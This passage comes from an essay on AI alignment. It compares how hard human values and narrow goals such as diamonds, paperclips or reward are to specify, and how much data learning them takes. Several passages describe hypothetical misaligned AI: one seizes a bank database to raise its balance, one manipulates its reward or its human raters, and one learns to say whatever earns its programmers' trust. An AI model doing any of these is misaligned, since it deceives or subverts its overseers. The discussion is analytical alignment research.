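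A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital had no formula that would make an AI do the same. There is a worked solution to a much smaller problem, though, by de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five squares. Its utility function U scores only the states of the old model, so it needs a translation φ from new states to old ones. It can then score a new state s as

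U(φ(s))

De Blanc had a computer search for the φ, and a reverse translation, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model.

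If someone found a general rule of this kind, it could translate any utility function. Its length would add the same number of bits to the diamond objective as to human values, so the diamond objective would be much more complex than it looks, but the gap between the two would not change.

But new discoveries also create borderline cases, and how to resolve them depends on the objective. An AI that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. For diamonds, adding the phrase "any number of neutrons" is enough to settle this. Arbital compares it to people learning that minds have parts and having to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts but not others. That decision involves empathy, planning, language and much else, so specifying human values would take far more additional bits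 than specifying diamonds.

A commenter on Arbital thought the whole problem came from using diamond as the example. Diamond has such a neat definition that people are tempted to write it by hand into a model of the world, and the commenter thought this approach was a dead end, both for diamonds and for anything people actually want. The commenter argued that an AI that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same mechanism to find programmers again after its model of physics changed. The commenter agreed, though, that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

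If the commenter is right, diamonds lose much of their advantage in practice, because engineers wouldn't use the one-page definition. They would have the AI learn about diamonds from examples, with the same procedure they would use for human flourishing. A commenter on Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* also doubts that diamonds are much easier to specify than what people really care about. *Diamond maximizer* itself argues that the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard, since building a diamond maximizer is hard too.

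### Paperclips, money, fitness and reward

A paperclip can be defined by its shape or its use. A definition by shape would describe a length of steel wire with three bends and specify how far the wire and the bends may vary. It would also need a minimum size, because an AI maximizing the number of paperclips would otherwise make them as small as steel allows. The whole definition might take a few kilobytes of code beyond what is needed to specify physics. A definition by use would describe something with which a person can hold sheets of paper together, so it would also have to define paper and people.

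The description length of one exact paperclip objective overstates how much information an AI would need to end up with a goal of roughly that kind, because many other versions would be about as dangerous. Filling the galaxy with misshapen paperclips, for example, would be as bad as filling it with good ones. There is much less room for error with human values, which an AI has to get right or close enough to right.

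Money is harder to specify as an objective than it looks, even though it is already a number. A bank balance is an entry in a database, and an AI whose only objective was a large entry could take over the database and type one in. To rule this out, the objective would have to refer to what the money can buy, which depends on other people being willing to accept it. If everyone who would take dollars were dead, a trillion dollars would be worth nothing. A full specification of wealth would need to cover people, their wants, property and contracts, so it would include a good part of what makes human values require such a long description.

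Natural selection made genes that were copied more often more common without needing to represent what a copy is. An engineer who wanted an AI to pursue reproductive fitness would have to define it. One simple definition is the number of DNA molecules with a particular sequence. This rule is short apart from the sequence itself, which could take up to 750 megabytes for a human genome unless the AI had a sample to read. But the AI would then do best by filling tanks with synthetic DNA. Counting living descendants is closer to what biologists mean by fitness, but it requires a definition of an organism, a rule for how similar a descendant has to be, and a number of generations. An AI that tried to spread copies of itself would face similar questions, such as whether a compressed or retrained copy counts.

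The reward signal avoids most of these difficulties. An AI's inputs stay the same when its theory of physics changes, so an instruction to maximise the numbers arriving on a certain channel keeps its meaning. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises in this way. The instruction must still specify a time horizon and what happens if the AI replaces the channel's hardware, but it is probably the shortest of the five.

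De Blanc nevertheless finds reward unsatisfactory as a goal. The people who build an AI care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, which the AI may try to manipulate. Reward's short description is therefore a problem, because the signal is likely to be simpler than whatever the builders intend it to stand for.

### Adding a world model

These specifications have to supply their own concepts, apart from physics. An alternative is to describe an object well enough for the AI to find it in whatever model it later learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes this for agents that learn their models from experience, to keep them from deluding themselves by tampering with their own inputs.

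In that case, the relevant measure is relative complexity. A commenter on Roger Dearnaley's estimate of the size of human values wrote that specifying them takes much less information given a snapshot of the internet or other observations of Earth, and that this lower figure is much more relevant to an AI whose goals are "contaminated by such data". Description length ignores running time, so in principle the snapshot is nearly as good as a trained model, since a fairly short training program can turn the snapshot into the model. A trained model is still more useful in practice because the computation has already been done.

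An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose it takes 100,000 bits to specify paperclips from scratch and 10 billion bits to specify human flourishing, which here stands for human values. Suppose also that a world model already has both concepts and gives shorter labels to the concepts it uses more often. If paperclips account for one in every 2^18 (about 260,000) concept uses, an efficient label for them takes 18 bits. If flourishing accounts for one in every 2^22 (about 4 million), its label takes 22 bits. Telling the AI to pursue whatever the label refers to takes another 200 bits.

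| Invented figures, in bits | Paperclips | Human flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| From nothing | 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| With a world model: instruction | 200 | 200 |
| With a world model: label | 18 | 22 |
| With a world model: total | 218 | 222 |

The description of flourishing was 100,000 times as long as the description of paperclips, but it is only 4 bits longer when both can refer to concepts in the AI's world model. The 10 billion bits are now in the world model, where they help the AI predict what people will do. They would also be useful to an AI that makes paperclips in a world full of people. If the model used the concept of flourishing more often than the concept of paperclips, flourishing would have the shorter label.

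This works only if the model contains flourishing in a form that a short label can pick out. *Convergence of abstractions* similarly says that if a system's world model represents human values accurately enough, a relatively simple design could point to that representation and optimise for it, though it adds that this is far from a sufficient plan for safety. A model might instead contain only the components of flourishing. William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake has eighteen entries, so with 20 bits to label each one and 10 bits to give it a weight, the list would take 540 bits. But people don't trade these things off at fixed rates. How much someone values a little more freedom depends on how safe and how lonely they are, and a rule that captured all of this could be very long if the model doesn't already contain it.

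John Wentworth has drawn the same distinction. He put at least 85 percent probability on the view that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that a wide variety of learning systems would arrive at, but he was less certain about human values themselves. That would make the paperclip objective simpler, because it needs only one such concept, while human values also include how people weigh the things they care about against each other.

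The concept also has to be accurate. Suppose the model's concepts of paperclips and flourishing are each missing one bit in a thousand. Filling in the missing bits takes 100 more bits for paperclips and 10 million for flourishing. Narrow objectives then regain most of their advantage, unless the missing details hardly matter.

Someone also has to know the label. In an example from Arbital, a model represents diamond as category number 803,844. Writing that number takes about 20 bits, but an engineer can't write it without knowing which number it is. The label also has to keep referring to the same thing as the model learns, which is de Blanc's problem again.

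*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain it with different hidden variables, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. The result could apply to a human and an AI, or to an old scientific theory and its replacement, such as Newtonian gravity and general relativity, an example from the paper. A pointer to a concept that met the conditions could survive a change of model, but the theorem doesn't establish whether human values meet them.

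### Which concept is "human values"?

Charlie Steiner, in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, objects to the hope that human values are a natural abstraction, a concept that people and a world-modelling AI would share in nearly the same form. He argues that there are too many such concepts. A model that predicts people well might separately represent what they say they want, what they choose, what they approve of, what keeps them healthy and what they would want after long reflection. All of these could pass for "human values" in ordinary conversation, but an AI that maximised some of them would do terrible things. An AI that maximised people's approval, for example, might manipulate them into approving.

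This objection barely affects the relative complexity. Choosing among a thousand candidates takes about 10 more bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. The difficulty is knowing which 10 bits are correct. This is less of a problem for paperclips, because most of the candidates would lead to much the same galaxy.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, in the sense that efficient learning algorithms favour them more strongly, so one candidate may stand out. A commenter answered that this concept may not be the values people would like an AI to optimise. Naturalness would then make a concept easy to point to, but the reply would still need a reason to think that the most natural candidate is also the best.

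An AI also might not have the concept at all. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when different systems settle on the same concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems are similar. This may not be a serious obstacle for an AI that learns from human writing, because the writing supplies much of the similarity. An AI that had learned only from telescopes might have a concept of diamond but no concept of flourishing or of paperclips.

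### Values and competence

A different comparison is between human values and competence, the ability to get things done whatever the goal is. One example is Arbital's claim that factual reasoning has a simple core and values have none. The claim implies that people should be suspicious if an AI gives good answers to moral questions unlike any in its training, because the AI is more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it than to have discovered a simple core of morality.

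*Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts on LessWrong, similarly claims that good is a smaller target than smart. The core of competence does seem easy to write down: consider the possible actions, find the one expected to produce the most X, and take it. A real system may need billions of parameters to do this well, but the description of what it is doing is still short.

However, that description leaves X unspecified, and a description of an AI with a particular goal has to specify it. This makes the description longer whether the goal is human values or paperclips. The comparison with competence therefore supports the view that it is easier to make an AI capable than to give it any goal chosen in advance. It doesn't show that human values are harder to specify than the goals an AI might have instead.

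Wentworth disagrees that complexity explains most of the difference between competence and alignment. He thinks alignment also has a relatively simple core. It is less simple than competence because it has to include some facts specific to humans, but he doesn't think there are enough of them to explain the difference. His explanation is that almost any sufficiently complex long-term reward signal favours competence, because an AI needs competence to earn the reward, while the vast majority of reward signals don't favour alignment. Even if a signal comes close to favouring alignment, the process that generates it is likely to be at least as simple and natural a target as alignment. For example, people who reward an AI whenever they judge that it has helped them are also rewarding it for affecting their judgement.

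This seems a better explanation than Arbital's for why competence comes more easily, because it doesn't depend on how long a description human values need. But very few reward signals would favour making paperclips either. Wentworth's argument supports the reward signal, or the process that produces it, as the rival objective to human values, because any reward signal rewards an agent for pursuing it.

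### When narrow objectives are simpler

For a machine with no prior knowledge, diamonds, paperclips defined by shape, and reward are almost certainly much simpler objectives than human values. So are money and fitness if money is defined crudely as a number in a database and fitness as a count of molecules. If the definitions have to capture what people mean by "money" and "fitness", it isn't clear that they are much simpler than human values.

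It is doubtful that an objective like making paperclips is simpler than the brain's innate reward function, which generates human values. Steven Byrnes's figures imply that the reward function takes 1 to 50 kilobytes to specify, and a careful definition of a paperclip by shape could take several kilobytes. Both descriptions leave out a good deal, and the reward function also produces no values without a life's experience.

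If a system's world model already has an accurate concept of human values, narrow objectives are at most slightly shorter to specify. That doesn't make human values a likely goal. A 20-bit label can distinguish about a million concepts, so if an AI acquired one of them at random as its goal, human values and paperclips would each have about a one in a million chance. Training doesn't choose goals at random, but an AI can still end up with a different goal because there are so many alternatives, even if none of them is simpler than human values.

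## How much more data do more complex values take, and can data alone identify them?

If developers can't write human values down, an AI has to learn them from examples. Values with a longer description might take more examples to learn. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is always enough, and this number grows in proportion to description length.

### The Occam bound

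Suppose an AI has to learn which outcomes are acceptable from a random sample of correctly labeled outcomes. It searches for a rule, or hypothesis, that reproduces all the labels. If b bits are enough to specify any hypothesis it considers, there are at most 2^b of them. One of them might fit the sample by luck but be wrong about many other outcomes.

Call a hypothesis bad if it mislabels at least a fraction ε of all outcomes. A bad hypothesis labels one random outcome correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). Since there are at most 2^b bad hypotheses, the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most

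2^b × e^(−εm)

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Karlin (2017) presents this in the lecture notes *CSE 522* as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Because there are few short hypotheses, it is unlikely that any bad one among them will fit a large sample.

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner has at least a 99 percent chance of finding a rule that is right at least 99 percent of the time.

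| Bits needed to specify a hypothesis | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 | 70,000 |
| 1 billion | 70 billion |

Each extra bit of description adds about 69 examples to the bound on how many are enough to learn a value. Only the bits the learner still needs, given what it already knows, count. In the invented example of paperclips and human flourishing, describing paperclips from nothing took 100,000 bits and describing flourishing took 10 billion, so the bound is about 7 million examples for paperclips and 700 billion for flourishing. For a learner whose world model already had both concepts, the descriptions took 218 and 222 bits, so about 15,600 examples would be enough for paperclips and 15,800 for flourishing.

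The number b depends on all the hypotheses the learner considers, not only the correct one. If a learner treated every billion-bit rule as equally plausible, the bound would be 70 billion examples even when the correct rule was to count paperclips. A simple objective has a smaller bound only if the learner prefers short rules, for example by choosing the shortest one that fits the data. The correct rule also fits the data, so the chosen rule can't be longer than it, and b is then roughly the length of the correct rule. Neural networks also tend to favour simple rules, though not by this exact measure.

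### Why fewer examples may be enough

The calculation adds up each bad hypothesis's chance of fitting the sample, as if no two could both fit the same sample. But nearly identical hypotheses tend to fit or fail together, so the bound can be far too high.

Suppose a person accepts every job offer above a certain salary threshold and declines the rest, and that the threshold takes 1,000 bits to write down. The Occam bound is 70,000 examples. But a learner could guess that the threshold is the lowest salary accepted so far. This guess is wrong only about offers between the true threshold and the guess. For these to make up more than 1 percent of all offers, none of the examples can have fallen in the 1 percent of offers just above the threshold. With 460 random examples, the chance of that is 0.99^460, just under 1 percent. So 460 examples are enough, no matter how many bits the threshold has.

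Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, compare the upper bound with a lower bound based on the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. Salary thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two salaries and rejects the higher. In the worst case, any learner needs more than

(d − 1) / (32ε)

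examples. Since d is never greater than b and may be much smaller, a long description doesn't prove that learning takes a lot of data.

The number of examples needed to learn human values therefore depends on why their description is long. If these values consist of a great many independent facts, as Arbital claims, d is about as large as the number of facts. Learning a billion independent yes-or-no facts with an error of 1 percent could take more than 3 billion examples. If much of the length comes from precise numbers, such as exactly how much safety someone would give up for a little more freedom, far fewer examples might be enough.

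Inconsistent labels raise the bound. People disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, so there may be no rule that fits all the labels. The learner must then look for the rule with the fewest errors, and it needs a sample large enough that each rule's error rate in the sample is close to its true error rate. For 1,000-bit rules and a margin of one percentage point, Karlin's formula for this case gives about 3.5 million examples, 50 times as many as with consistent labels.

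The guarantee also holds only if the cases on which the rule will be used come from the same source as the examples, whatever that source is. Suppose one outcome in a million involves somebody altering people's brains to make them content. A sample of 70,000 outcomes will probably contain none of these, and a rule that gets all of them wrong could still be 99.9999 percent accurate. For 1,000-bit rules, the bound for bringing the error below one in a million is 700 million examples. If a powerful AI can bring about outcomes that have never happened before, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

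### Learning from behaviour

People reveal much of what they value through their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving. Drivers balance going fast against keeping their distance from other cars, staying away from the curb and not changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could say exactly how much weight each of these should have.

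They assume that the reward for a situation s is a weighted sum of k features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes something like whether the car is in the middle lane. The learner can observe the features but doesn't know the weights. Rewards are multiplied by γ for each step into the future, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead and γ = 0.99 to about 100.

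The learner doesn't have to find the true weights. If its driving produces the same discounted total of every feature as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore guesses weights under which the expert does better than every policy (way of driving) found so far, works out the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's advantage is at most ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result will be within ε of the expert's performance if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

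m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

A 2026 post on LessWrong, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, applies this formula to human values. It compares values with 10 features to values with 1,000, taking ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

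The larger number of features takes about 177 times as many demonstrations, which the post rounds to 200. It concludes that people can align an AI with human values only because evolution routed human motivation through a small number of channels. It adds that "we are doomed" if learning values takes 20 billion demonstrations. The author had worked on the argument for a few hours and was confident in its direction but not in the numbers.

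The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, but the post treats the number as a minimum. It also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 percent. But ε is on the scale of total reward, which can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. The tolerance in the bottom row is therefore 0.1 percent. With a tolerance of 10 percent, 12,000 demonstrations are enough for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

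Even the 177-fold difference mostly disappears under a better analysis. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound for a similar algorithm in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε′ is at most a third of ε. Going from 10 features to 1,000 now increases the number of demonstrations by a factor of only 1.8, from about 11,000 to 19,000 at a tolerance of 10 percent if other errors are negligible. The increase is small because every demonstration provides information about all the features at once. For example, a recording of someone driving to work shows their speed, their distance from other cars and how often they change lanes. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

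Both results assume that the learner already knows the features, but the complexity of human values could be in the features themselves. "Nobody is lonely" could be a single feature, but recognizing whether it is true might take a very long program. A commenter on the LessWrong post made this objection to evidence that language models represent good and bad along only a few directions. The commenter wrote that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but that this doesn't mean anyone could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. So the number of features isn't the description length of human values, and it doesn't determine how much data a learner would need if it also had to learn the features.

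The post also argues that people's inconsistency, which seems to make human values hopeless to learn, may be evidence that those values have a simple underlying structure. If the brain compresses thousands of considerations into a few signals, it has to discard some differences between situations, and people will contradict themselves as a result. For example, an innate reward for sweetness doesn't distinguish fruit from soft drinks, so people may keep buying drinks they wish they didn't want.

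That is possible, but people with a thousand separate values would also contradict themselves whenever those values conflicted, and so would people who were tired or distracted. Inconsistency is therefore weak evidence for a small number of features. The post suggests a better test, in which people compare many pairs of options and a model tries to predict their next answer. If there are about 10 underlying dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons.

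### Questions the data never settle

Learning could fail even with a very large number of examples. In Arbital's case of a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the labelled examples might never include the distinctions that 50 of the bytes depend on. For example, if every happy life in the data belongs to someone conscious, the examples don't show whether consciousness matters. By the Occam bound, 555,000 examples are enough to learn an 8,000-bit rule to within 1 percent, but that accuracy applies only to cases like those in the data, where the 50 bytes make no difference. Since 50 bytes are 400 bits, as many as 2^400 specifications could fit every example.

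Choosing the examples carefully would reduce the number needed. Each answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out up to half of the remaining specifications, so 400 well-chosen questions could in principle settle all 400 bits. But someone would have to think of the right questions, such as whether a happy life is worth anything if nobody is there to experience it. People would also have to answer reliably about situations they have never been in.

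De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general difficulty the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show it. An AI could learn everything he has ever expressed a view about and still be wrong about the scorpion. Statistics can fill some of these gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from the tastes of similar listeners. But they are less useful when a choice depends on someone's personal circumstances, and useless when nothing similar has happened before. The problem gets worse as an AI becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes that nobody has experienced.

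His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values being healthy. In his model, the value of an outcome o is the value it has for its own sake, r(o), plus its expected effect on other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

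In one of his examples, a woman named Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. Vaccination is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if r is zero. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. An AI that assumed she found vaccination rewarding in itself would get this case wrong, and could not infer that she also wants to avoid flu by other means.

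De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values aren't irreducibly complex, because this structure makes them predictable. He is right that the structure greatly reduces how much an AI has to learn from behaviour. An AI that knew what people care about for its own sake and had a good world model could work out most of their other values, including their attitude to disasters that have never happened. But the argument that human values are complex mainly concerns what people care about for its own sake, and his formula takes those values as given. If some of the 50 missing bytes concern whether consciousness matters in itself, an AI can't work them out by calculating consequences.

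The model also requires information about what people believe. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An AI that has already learned that Ben hates anchovies can tell which is more likely, but the other behaviour it learned this from may have been mistaken too.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity remains even if the AI has perfect knowledge of how a person would behave in every situation. They treat a person's behaviour, written π, as the product of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

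p(R) = π

The planner p includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An AI that observes only the person's behaviour π has to work out both p and the reward function R, and many different pairs of p and R produce exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose Dana chooses between salad and cake twice a day. She always takes salad at lunch and cake at dinner. Here are five explanations, all of which predict her choices perfectly:

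| Explanation | What Dana wants | How she chooses | What an AI should serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak willpower | Salad at both meals | Well at lunch, badly at dinner | Salad twice |
| Weak willpower, reversed | Cake at both meals | Badly at lunch, well at dinner | Cake twice |
| Fully rational | Salad at lunch, cake at dinner | Always takes what she wants most | Salad, then cake |
| Fully anti-rational | Cake at lunch, salad at dinner | Always takes what she wants least | Cake, then salad |
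| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed habit | Anything |

The AI could serve Dana four different menus, and each is best according to some explanation of her behavior. Watching her for another ten years wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every behaviour π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For example, p can ignore its input and always produce π. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward. They also apply an earlier result about an AI that knows nothing about the reward. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward for which its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) is at least half the largest regret possible.

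Researchers usually deal with this kind of result by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that doesn't work here. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that together explain π can get π by running one on the other. So for any such pair,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the behaviour itself. But it takes only a few extra bits to turn a description of the behaviour into the last three explanations in the table. For the indifferent one, the planner is a copy of π and the reward is always zero. For the fully rational one, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward. For the fully anti-rational one, the rewards are negative and the planner takes the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three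 degenerate, and their descriptions are all within a few bits of the shortest possible.

Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from its reverse. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it is given and then does what p would do. The two minus signs cancel, and they add only a few bits to the description. An AI that chose the wrong explanation would try to bring about what the person least wants.

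Because description length depends on the programming language, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict these results to languages in which simple operations, such as flipping a sign, have short programs. They also find that measures of complexity that include running time don't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate explanations above, but they expect other degenerate explanations to meet that requirement.

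They also argue, but don't prove, that an explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers have a larger effect on how much people will pay for chocolate than on how much they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and judgements about this vary between cultures and even within one person. If this claim is right, preferring simpler explanations would favour the wrong one, rather than just failing to decide between them.

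One objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to physics, yet simplicity appears to work well there. Scientists explain events with laws and initial conditions, but a single "law" containing the whole history of the universe in compressed form would be an equally short explanation. Simplicity may still work in physics because the shortest description of that history includes the real laws as a recognizable part. The same might be true of people if their brains contain something like a reward and a separate planner. Otherwise, even the shortest description of human behaviour might have no part that corresponds to what people want.

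The theorem applies to simple objectives as well as complex values. Someone watching a factory make paperclips could conclude that its owner wants to avoid making them but is very bad at it. But a programmer can write down a paperclip objective without inferring it from behaviour. If human values are too complex to write down, developers have to infer them from evidence that people produce, and the ambiguity becomes a practical problem.

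### What can settle the ambiguity

An AI that only has to do as well as people can avoid the problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's performance without finding the true reward, and an AI could serve Dana what she already eats without learning why she eats it. Identifying the values behind people's behaviour matters when they want an AI to improve on their choices, or to act where there is no human behaviour to copy.

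It also matters when an AI can influence people. Suppose the AI gives Dana a drug that makes her ask for cake at every meal. If it assumes that she always asks for what she wants most, it will conclude that in her drugged state she wants cake. To recognize this as manipulation, the AI must be able to conclude that she is acting against her own values.

Many systems assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. This assumption rules out the anti-rational explanation. But in Dana's case, it leads the AI to conclude that she wants cake at dinner, even if she regrets it every night. A weaker assumption is that people get what they want more often than not. If Dana chose cake at only one meal in ten, this assumption would favour the explanation that she wants salad and occasionally gives in. But it would still fail for any mistake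 people make most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

The theorem also applies to what people say, because speech is a form of behaviour. If Dana tells the AI that she wishes she ate salad at dinner, the reversed explanation can account for this by adding that she says the opposite of what she wants. This sounds absurd because people normally assume that others mean what they say, but the behaviour itself doesn't establish that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and argue that every method of inferring values needs some.

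The assumption that people mostly mean what they say is short and very informative. It would let an AI rule out the reversed explanation of nearly everything Dana does and ask her about situations she has never faced. But people are sometimes polite or dishonest, and they often don't know what they would want. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. An AI would therefore also need a way to decide which of a person's statements to believe.

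Looking inside the brain might provide evidence that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she decides to match his bet. Her decision fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she bet because those chances were high or because they were low.

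That works only if they can tell which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob. Steven Byrnes raised a similar issue with Armstrong, guessing that Armstrong would say a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a function for extracting the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it. If Byrnes is right that the brain has separate circuits for innate rewards, neuroscientists might be able to identify those circuits and at least avoid getting the sign wrong. But they would have only part of the generator, and would still have to work out the values that a particular life had produced.

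The missing information may be small. If an AI has narrowed the possibilities down to the right explanation and its reverse, a single bit is enough to choose between them. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. If those assumptions are innate, they must fit within the roughly 75 megabytes of the genome that natural selection maintains, and they probably take up far less. If people learn some of them from their culture instead, an AI trained on human writing will encounter the same judgements about who wanted what and who made a mistake. But it would still need a reason to treat those judgements as a guide to what people value, rather than just as more behaviour to predict.

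## Does training favour the simpler of two objectives that fit the data?

When several objectives fit the training examples, which one an AI learns depends on the learning process. Suppose developers train an AI to run a stationery factory and reward it for decisions that are good for people. In every situation that comes up in training, people are better off with more paperclips, so the AI would earn full reward whether it aimed for what people value or only for more paperclips. Suppose also that the learning process has a simplicity bias, meaning it tends to settle on the simpler of several solutions that fit its data. If the paperclip objective is simpler, the AI will probably learn that one, and the developers won't find out until it faces a situation where making more paperclips is bad for people.

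How worrying this is depends on how strong the bias is and whether the kind of simplicity it favours is related to goals.

### How examples can outweigh a simpler rival

A common way to model a simplicity bias is to give each objective a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is its description length given what the learner already knows. Each extra bit halves the weight. Before any examples, the odds in favour of the paperclip objective P over human values V are

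2^(K(V) − K(P)) to 1

In the invented example of a learner with a world model, human flourishing takes 4 more bits to specify than paperclips, so the odds are 2^4, or 16 to 1, in favour of paperclips.

Only examples on which the two objectives disagree can change these odds. A million situations in which more paperclips are good for people would leave them at 16 to 1. But suppose the AI sees a case in which an extra shift would exhaust the factory's workers, and the label says not to run it. If labels are never wrong, this one example rules out P. If a third of labels are wrong, the label is twice as likely under V as under P, which offsets one bit. If a tenth are wrong, it is nine times as likely, which offsets about 3.2 bits. At that error rate, two such examples would change the odds from 16 to 1 against human values to about 5 to 1 in favour.

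For a learner that started from nothing, the gap in the same example was almost 10 billion bits, and closing it would take more than 3 billion examples of this kind.

Other objectives besides V still fit the data after P is ruled out, such as "make paperclips, except when it would exhaust the workers." But each exception makes the patched objective longer. Suppose an exception takes 20 bits to describe. If V is 4 bits longer than P, one exception makes the patched objective longer than V, but if V is 10 billion bits longer, it takes more than 500 million exceptions.

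### Simple functions and the space of weights

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes. Many settings of the weights produce the same function. If far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, a search through the weights is more likely to find a simple one.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) set the weights of a small network at random up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The network has seven inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one output. Each input and the output is either 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination. The network can produce almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists.

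If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion random networks would almost certainly all have computed different ones. Instead, some functions appeared many times. The formula that fits the counts implies that about one random network in 89 computes the most common function, and that this function is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolated, since a sample of 10 billion gives little information about functions much rarer than one in 10 billion.

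The common functions were all simple according to Lempel-Ziv complexity, which works like a file compressor and gives low scores to lists with a lot of repetition. The reason is easiest to see for the function that always outputs 0. A network computes it whenever the last neuron needs a stronger signal than the other neurons can supply, and a huge range of weights has that effect. To produce an irregular list of 128 answers, many of the weights have to be within fairly narrow ranges. The results also agree with a theoretical bound,

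P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the simplicity bias to test whether it explains why networks learn well. They trained a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the rest. To weaken the bias, they drew the starting weights from a wider range. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test. When the correct function was simple, networks with the stronger bias made fewer errors than those with the weaker one. When it was very complex, both did badly.

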